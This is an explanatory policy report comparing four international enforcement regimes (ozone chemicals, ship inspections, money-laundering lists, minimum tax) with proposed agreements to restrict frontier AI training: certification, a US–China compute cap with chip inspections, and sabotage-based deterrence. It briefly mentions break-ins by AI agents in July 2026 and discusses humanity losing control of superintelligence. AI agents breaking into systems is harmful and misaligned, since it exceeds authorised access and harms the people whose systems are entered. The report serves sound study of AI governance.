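Withholding chips is a fairly new way to restrain a permissive country, but governments have used similar pressure in other fields for decades. Four international regimes were designed for cases where one country could profit by allowing what others restrict. They cover ozone-destroying chemicals, unsafe ships, money laundering and corporate tax. None depends entirely on the permissive country's consent, because other countries can act against its exports, ships and banks, or against the companies that book profits there.

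### The ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and use, but a country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and supplied everyone else.

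The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing these products from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties.

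Richer parties faced a different restriction on exports. The treaty limited each country's consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, these countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party. Its official consumption would have been 70 tonnes before 1993 but 100 afterwards, so each sale to a non-party used up part of the exporting country's allowance.

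Later amendments extended the import ban to more chemicals, according to the current text from UNEP. In an official message at the time, the Global Atmosphere Division warned that countries that failed to ratify the 1990 amendment would count as non-parties for the chemicals it added. But a non-party could escape the trade ban by showing that it obeyed the same limits, so the ban put pressure on countries to follow the limits whether or not they had signed.

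Staying out became less attractive as more countries joined, because fewer customers and suppliers remained outside. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined. How much the trade ban contributed is hard to tell, since richer countries also paid developing countries to switch, gave them extra time, and had companies ready to sell substitutes. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

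The trade ban left some gaps. The treaty raised the possibility of also banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and UNEP lists a later decision on whether this was feasible. Customs officers can't detect CFCs in a circuit board that was cleaned with them. The ban also doesn't address cheating inside member countries. After 2012, scientists sampling the air noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019, after the discovery became public and China took action. The extra emissions probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

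### Port inspections and lenient flags

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country's law then applies on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have attracted huge fleets with low taxes and freedom to hire crews from anywhere. If one of them also ignored safety, owners could save money by registering there, but a cargo ship has to enter other countries' ports, where inspectors can board it and detain it until the owner repairs it. Under the main safety and labour conventions, inspectors must treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than others, so an owner can't avoid the standards by registering in a country that never accepted them.

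The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates these inspections for 27 active members in Europe and North America. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found defects in about 60 percent of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18 percent. The members also banned 19 ships from their ports.

The Paris MoU publishes a White, Grey and Black List of flags based on three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as the acceptable limit, but leaves room for bad luck. According to the Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), a flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if it has more detentions than

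0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

For the Comoros, with 254 inspections, the limit was 25 detentions. Inspectors made 59.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
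| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three big lenient registers are all on the White List, though Panama is close to losing its place. They still compete on tax and staffing, but most of their ships pass inspection. They have a commercial reason to keep it that way, because ships under White List flags can qualify as low-risk and be inspected less often, and a register whose ships are repeatedly detained in ports like Rotterdam will lose customers.

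These figures don't prove that inspections made ships safer, since insurers and cargo owners also demand decent standards. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, from the organisation that coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, reports that accidents there have declined and that the accident rate is strongly correlated with the detention rate. But the Tokyo MoU is judging its own work, and newer ships could explain some of the improvement.

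The trend in Europe is less encouraging. The detention rate rose from 2.94 percent in 2020 to 4.18 percent in 2025, which the Paris MoU considers a possible sign of declining standards. It is also worried about ships that sail along members' coasts without entering a port, and about "false flags", where a ship claims a registration it doesn't have. Some tankers carrying sanctioned oil do both. Port inspections put little pressure on owners who no longer need to use members' ports.

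### Lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls

A bank in a lenient country can help criminals elsewhere hide their money. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and it evaluates countries against them. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on its "grey list". Those that don't cooperate go on the "black list", and FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries, including Panama and the Cayman Islands, and the black list had only Iran and North Korea.

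Grey-listing works through the foreign banks that hold accounts for local banks and pass on their international payments. It doesn't formally restrict any transaction, but when FATF lists a country, a foreign bank may have to check payments involving that country more carefully and may worry about its own regulator's view. It may decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble.

Economists disagree about how much gray-listing costs the listed country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It used a statistical technique called lasso to choose which other influences to control for, such as growth and global interest rates, and found that capital inflows averaged 7.6 percent of GDP lower when a country was on the list.

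Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a drop of only 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Their figure may be smaller partly because they tried to separate the effect of publishing the list from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. They also looked for a sudden change on the publication date and found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back, probably because banks take longer to rebuild a relationship than to end one.

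Earlier research was more mixed. One study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect on bank flows, while another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer international payments but sent about as many as before. Countries get listed because their institutions are weak, and investors may already be avoiding them for that reason. The two newer studies try to correct for this, and both find a loss large enough to matter to a government.

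Neither study measures whether money laundering fell. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained flows around the time of listing, so some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels. A government can also pass the laws that evaluators ask for and then enforce them badly. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, with economic costs. They found that the loss was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. A rich financial centre would probably lose less from being listed.

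### A tax that other countries can collect

The global minimum tax removes most of the advantage a tax haven can offer. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. More than 60 countries and territories have adopted the rules.

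Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment there, it owes another €10 million. GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains who gets the money:

1. The haven can collect it through its own top-up tax.
2. If the haven doesn't, the parent company's country can, in this case Germany.
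3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop rule.

The company pays €15 million in total either way, so the haven gains nothing by being lenient and gives away €10 million it could have kept.

*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that three tax havens, Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda, expect large gains in revenue under Pillar 2, the global minimum corporate tax. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. He has an interest in sounding confident, and an Oxford tax specialist told the newspaper that companies were still waiting to see how the rules would work.

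Leigh Thomas of Reuters reports that the tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. The estimate comes from the OECD's *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, which compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Companies above the threshold paid higher effective rates and showed no clear sign of cutting jobs or investment. But one year is a short time to detect investments that companies decided not to make. The Cato Institute, an American think tank critical of the tax, argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the damage to investment is still to come and that revenue has fallen short of the OECD's forecasts.

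Profit shifting, booking profits in a tax haven when the business happens elsewhere, is harder to observe. Using a model, the OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will eventually reduce it by 23 to 45 percent. That would be a big change, but more than half of the profit shifting would continue.

### The American exemption

The United States never adopted the global minimum tax rules, but it had enough power to change how other countries apply them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a "revenge tax" on companies and investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. Fortune (2026) reports that they dropped it in June as the Trump administration renegotiated the deal. The new terms followed on 5 January 2026, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* says that 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to them.

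Other countries can no longer use the second and third steps against groups with an American parent company for financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. The first step still applies, so Singapore can charge its own top-up tax on an American company's Singaporean profits. Mastercard's tax benefit in Singapore, for example, shrank by $223 million under the minimum tax, according to the campaign group FACT Coalition.

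A country can qualify for the exemption if its headline corporate tax rate is at least 20 percent and it has suitable minimum taxes on its companies' profits at home and abroad. So far only the United States has qualified. The exemption was still in place in September 2026, when the OECD added it to the standard tax return for these groups, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance*. Governments have promised to review its effects by 2029.

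If the company in the example were American, the haven could still collect the €10 million. But if it chose not to, Germany and the others could no longer collect it instead. The company would owe only what the United States charged under its own minimum tax, which averages foreign profits across countries and so can miss a low rate in one of them. The haven could again offer American companies a tax advantage. Wolters Kluwer expects the exemption to make domestic top-up taxes less attractive for some countries.

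TaxProf Blog's *Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* review of filings from nearly 500 companies, which concluded that the American withdrawal from the deal had let companies avoid at least $40 billion in tax since the start of 2025. Semafor's *Treasury counters on offshore tax havens* quotes a Treasury official's reply that such articles "do not represent the full picture". She said that Congress had never enacted the tax and that American groups already faced American minimum taxes.

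The January deal also lets countries compete for real investment by giving companies tax breaks for research, wages or production. These breaks don't trigger the top-up as long as they stay under a cap linked to payroll and physical assets, so a haven with few workers or factories can't offer much.

### What the regimes had in common

In each case, the lenient country or the businesses using it needed something that the members controlled. CFC producers needed customers, shipowners needed ports, and banks needed foreign banks to handle their payments. Companies can't easily move all their profits out of reach of the countries where they are based and operate. This pressure works badly against a country that can withhold as much as the members can. The United States could threaten companies and investors from the countries that wanted to tax its multinationals, and it got an exemption that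 Guernsey could not have obtained.

Members also have to be able to see violations. Inspectors can walk through a ship, tax officials can read a company's accounts, and scientists can detect a banned gas in the air thousands of kilometres from the factory. Money laundering is designed to be hidden, so FATF has to rely heavily on evaluating a country's laws and institutions. This may be why it is easier to show that FATF's lists reduce investment than that they reduce crime.

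Enforcement is more reliable when members gain from it. Germany raises revenue by taxing what a haven leaves untaxed. Port inspections protect the inspecting country's own coast, and bans on imported CFCs protected local companies that had invested in substitutes. Banks that avoid a grey-listed country reduce their own legal risk, though honest businesses there bear much of the harm. Chip controls look less reliable because the exporting country's companies lose sales.

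A regime can start without every country if a few members control enough of the activity it regulates, so a haven can't block it by refusing to join. The Montreal Protocol could take effect with eleven ratifications if those countries accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. A single port can detain a ship, and under the original tax rules, the country where a parent company was based could collect the missing tax by itself.

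All four regimes could also tolerate some failure. Eliminating 95 percent of CFC emissions gives the ozone layer most of the protection that eliminating all of them would. A minimum tax that stops a third of profit shifting still raises billions, and detaining one dangerous ship helps even if another gets through.

An agreement on frontier AI might not have this advantage. If nine of the ten countries in the earlier example forbid a dangerous training run and the tenth allows it, the whole model still gets built. The agreement would still reduce the risk if the tenth country were no more eager than the others to go ahead, since the chance of a mistaken approval would fall from 82 to 16 percent. But the country that stays out is likely to be the one that most wants the run.

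## Could an international agreement stop a permissive country from deciding for all?

An international agreement could probably keep a small country from hosting a frontier training run, because the members could refuse to supply it with chips. It would be much harder to stop the United States, China, or a member that breaks the rules in secret. Of three proposals, one would certify countries, another would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide limit on training, and the third would rely on rival powers to sabotage each other's most threatening projects.

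### How the three proposals work

Trager and colleagues propose a certification body that would check a country's AI laws and whether the government enforces them, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. A few major countries could found it and agree on the standards later, so the proposal itself sets no limit on training. To keep its certificate, a member would have to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps also exports of specialised chips to them. The proposal doesn't cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

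Agreeing on the standards could take a long time. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all twenty jurisdictions they studied regulate the same four functions in similar terms, but the jurisdictions disagree about which models to cover. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI or something like it, fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold that triggers the rules.

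Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe, which they say could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

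Under the 2025 draft, every member would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> could use only methods on an approved list and would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the council in charge.

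These limits are very low, with the upper one at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. On the assumptions used earlier for a run at California's threshold, about 320 H100 chips could reach the upper limit in three months, at a rental cost of $1.4 million to $2.8 million. The leading Chinese open models of last winter took four to six times as much computing as that limit. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power.

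Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to restrain each other even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A superpower would therefore sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, and each side would hold back because it expected the other to respond this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, extend to bombing a data centre.

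| | Certification | US–China agreement | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A country's rules or enforcement fall below the standards | A run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or an unapproved one above 10<sup>22</sup> | A rival's project looks threatening |
| How others find out | Reviews of laws and enforcement | Chip registers, inspectors, spying and whistleblowers | Mostly spying |
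| Penalty | Loss of trade and chips | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage |
| Who has to take part | A few major countries | The United States and China, then almost everyone | At least two powers able to sabotage each other |

### A small country invites a developer

Suppose a small country with cheap electricity promises a frontier developer complete freedom. Certification would work well against it if the members included the countries that control the chip supply. Without new chips, the country could not build a data centre large enough for a frontier training run.

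The import ban would add less pressure. A small country may export few products with AI in them. Trager and colleagues would let members ban any goods "whose supply chains embody AI", but customs officers could hardly enforce this, because nothing in a shirt or a machine part shows whether AI helped to design it. The Montreal Protocol had the same difficulty with circuit boards that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs.

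The US–China agreement would also deny chips to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues propose offering security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, to countries that join. They propose threatening the rest with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting a project heading towards superintelligence.

But refusing to sell a country new chips would not enforce the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because many countries already have far more than 320 suitable chips. The coalition would have to find those chips and persuade or force their owners to accept monitoring. A looser agreement covering only the largest training runs would be easier to enforce against a small country, though enforcement would get harder as the computing needed for a given ability fell.

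A small country would also have trouble attracting an American developer if President Trump carried out a recent threat. On 20 November 2026 he said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants to keep investment at home, but the ban would affect a permissive host in much the same way as a safety treaty.

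Deterrence might be less reliable here. A small country couldn't defend its data centre against American or Chinese sabotage, but neither power would necessarily bother. They would have a strong reason to stop a project that might overtake them, and a weaker one to stop a less advanced model that could help terrorists.

### A major power refuses to join

If China stayed out of a certification scheme, members would have to stop buying Chinese goods that contain AI, which could include phones, cars and factory machinery. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up much American software while still depending on American chips. Some would probably ask for an exemption, as happened with the global minimum tax. Trager and colleagues expect the trade rules to attract more members over time. That could work for most countries, but a country that supplies what the members need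 has much less reason to join.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose can't work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

The researchers admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, since many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and governments act on far smaller risks from nuclear power. This argument is reasonable to someone who accepts that estimate, but it gives no reason to sign to a leader who thinks the risk is close to zero or who fears a rival's victory more. The researchers therefore also describe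 a gradual route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Deterrence is the only one of the three that doesn't need the major power's consent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some promise in it, because each side would slow down instead of speeding up to stay ahead. But the paper considers a permanent halt to progress implausible and warns of military escalation. If data centres became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, a government could carry out its threat only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

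Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation, and they give this as a reason not to start one. But their approach still leaves most countries with no part in the decision. In the ten-country example, the eight that could not threaten a superpower's data centres would depend on the other two to judge correctly which projects to attack.

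### A member cheats in secret

A certification body would struggle to catch a government that passed good laws and then broke them itself. The government might not need to cheat, because it could carry out the run as a military project, which the scheme doesn't cover.

Scher and colleagues designed much of their agreement around this problem. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each member would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into sites it had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

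The limit of 16 chips works by making an illegal run very slow. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, compared with three months for 320. If the coalition had a 3 percent chance of discovering a secret run in any given month (a number invented for illustration), it would discover a three-month run 9 percent of the time and a five-year run 84 percent of the time. The draft treats chips with fast connections between them as one group, even if they are in different buildings, to stop people from spreading a run over many small sites.

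Better training methods would gradually defeat this limit on chips. If they kept cutting the computing needed by a factor of three each year, within two years 16 chips could train a model in about seven months that matched one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. The draft therefore also bans some research into better methods. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think the limit on chips would otherwise have to keep tightening until it covered home computers.

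The research ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can work on an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar method when a developer asked for permission to use it. These measures could work against a company with many employees who might talk, but a small team in a government laboratory would be much harder to catch.

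It would also be hard to find all the chips. If inspectors found 99.9 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 20,000 could still do about sixty runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the same time. But a government using them all for one California-sized run would have to bring them together for almost five months and supply them with about 28 megawatts of power. Other countries would be much more likely to notice that. Verification is therefore more promising for very large runs than for the much smaller ones that this draft would also prohibit.

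The draft also has a weakness in how the coalition would order an inspection of a suspicious site. Its third article leaves the decision to the council, whose members must agree unanimously. Read on its own, this would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. Both could still use their own spies and satellites, and their inspectors would already be at declared sites, but surprise inspections would matter most at secret sites.

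Suspicion alone could end the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a leader who suspected a hidden project would have to choose between trusting the inspections and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first. Deterrence has a similar problem, since a country can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and the threat of sabotage gives countries more reason to hide their projects.

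### What inspectors can check now

Governments could already verify some of this. Intelligence agencies probably know where most of the large AI data centres are. Inspectors could count the chips in those centres and trace new chips from the few factories that make them. They could also draw on experience from arms control. American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first years of the START I nuclear treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

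It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. The same chip can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, and current chips have only limited security features that could prove to an outsider which it is doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would, for now, need continuing physical access to the chips. They hope engineers will develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that report a chip's activity remotely, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. These mechanisms are still at an early stage, and the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install any update that adds them.

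Inspections would also expose secrets. A developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data. Under the draft, this access would be supervised and recorded, and inspectors could not take storage devices away, but an inspector with engineering experience could still remember a good idea. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

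Even perfect monitoring of chips wouldn't measure danger directly. The draft limits computing operations because inspectors can count them. It would allow people to keep using existing models but limit further training of those models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would keep people from making large changes to models they had downloaded. The limit doesn't cover better prompts or tools, which can make a model more useful without changing its parameters.

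Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe merely through use. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control how people use models, which would require more invasive measures. They wrote this in November 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026. Those break-ins were not catastrophes, but they make it harder to assume that a treaty could safely omit controls on the use of existing models.

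### Could anyone correct a mistaken ban?

An agreement that stops one permissive country from deciding for everyone may also stop one country from correcting the others' mistake. The earlier formula illustrates this trade-off for two countries whose regulators each independently misjudge a run 15.9 percent of the time.

| Rule | A harmful run goes ahead | A beneficial run is blocked |
|---|---|---|
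| Either country can permit it | 29% | 3% |
| Both must permit it | 3% | 29% |

Scher and colleagues propose roughly the second rule for medium-sized runs, since either an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. Runs above the upper limit would be illegal, even if they seemed very beneficial, unless the coalition made an exception.

They reply that building a dangerous model is a worse mistake than waiting too long for a beneficial one, because the world can build the beneficial model later but nobody can reverse human extinction. The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. This is a strong defence if extinction is a realistic possibility. Still, a delay isn't fully reversible, because people may die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure.

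The draft would also make it hard to end the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in solving problems of AI control, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have set up strong protections against misuse. But the council can act only by consensus, so either power could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. A supermajority vote like Weitzman's would prevent this in a larger council, though neither power seems likely to accept being outvoted. A simpler solution would be for the ban to expire unless the members renewed it, but then either power could end it by refusing.

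Many people would object to giving two governments so much power. Their inspectors would decide what other countries could train, their officials would track chips and researchers around the world, and other countries could join the council only if both governments agreed. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards.

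That is a fair answer to someone who expects a private company to build superintelligence soon. It is less reassuring to countries such as Brazil or India, which would have to accept decisions by two governments their citizens can't vote out. A larger council would be more representative, but if it decided by consensus, each new member would gain a veto.

The agreement could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Their developers could continue to offer them, but a new company could not lawfully train a competitor with as much computation. The limit on further training would also keep the established companies from improving their models much, and anyone could keep using the open-weight ones. Scher and colleagues also expect the United States to lose its technological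 lead. Even so, a company with a good model and no new rivals would be in a strong position.

Certification gives countries more freedom. Each could write its own laws as long as they met the common standards, and a country that disagreed could stay out and accept the loss of trade. That would make a mistaken ban easier to correct, but a country that wanted to permit a dangerous training run could also stay out.

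### What governments have agreed so far

No diplomatic step taken by early December 2026 requires any country to stop a training run or release. The United States and China have agreed mostly to hold talks.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had held talks on AI by 24 September. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel could help after an accident like the one in the hospital example, where the victims' governments didn't know the model existed, but only if the two countries involved were the United States and China.

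It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue.

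The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither understanding covers the training or release of a commercial model.

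On 20 November Trump went further and said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". This was a change, since he had opposed new restrictions, but WGCU reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. These aims conflict to some extent. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China would have little reason to let its chips be inspected if it expected the Americans to use the results to restrict its supply.

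Other steps involve companies more than countries. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press describes the accord as self-policing, and no foreign government signed it. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for developers to pace their work and promised to admit outside evaluators. Their companies could withdraw those promises, and developers in other countries have no duty to follow them.

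Amodei and Altman also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but a briefing creates no obligations, and the United States or China could veto any resolution that followed.

A much stricter approach has some support in the US Congress. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. But Trump still opposes such rules, and an American ban would not apply to China.

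Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree on an AI safety "pact" at their summit in Manchester next November. According to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. He will probably begin with private talks and avoid any major move when he receives the presidency from Trump in Miami.
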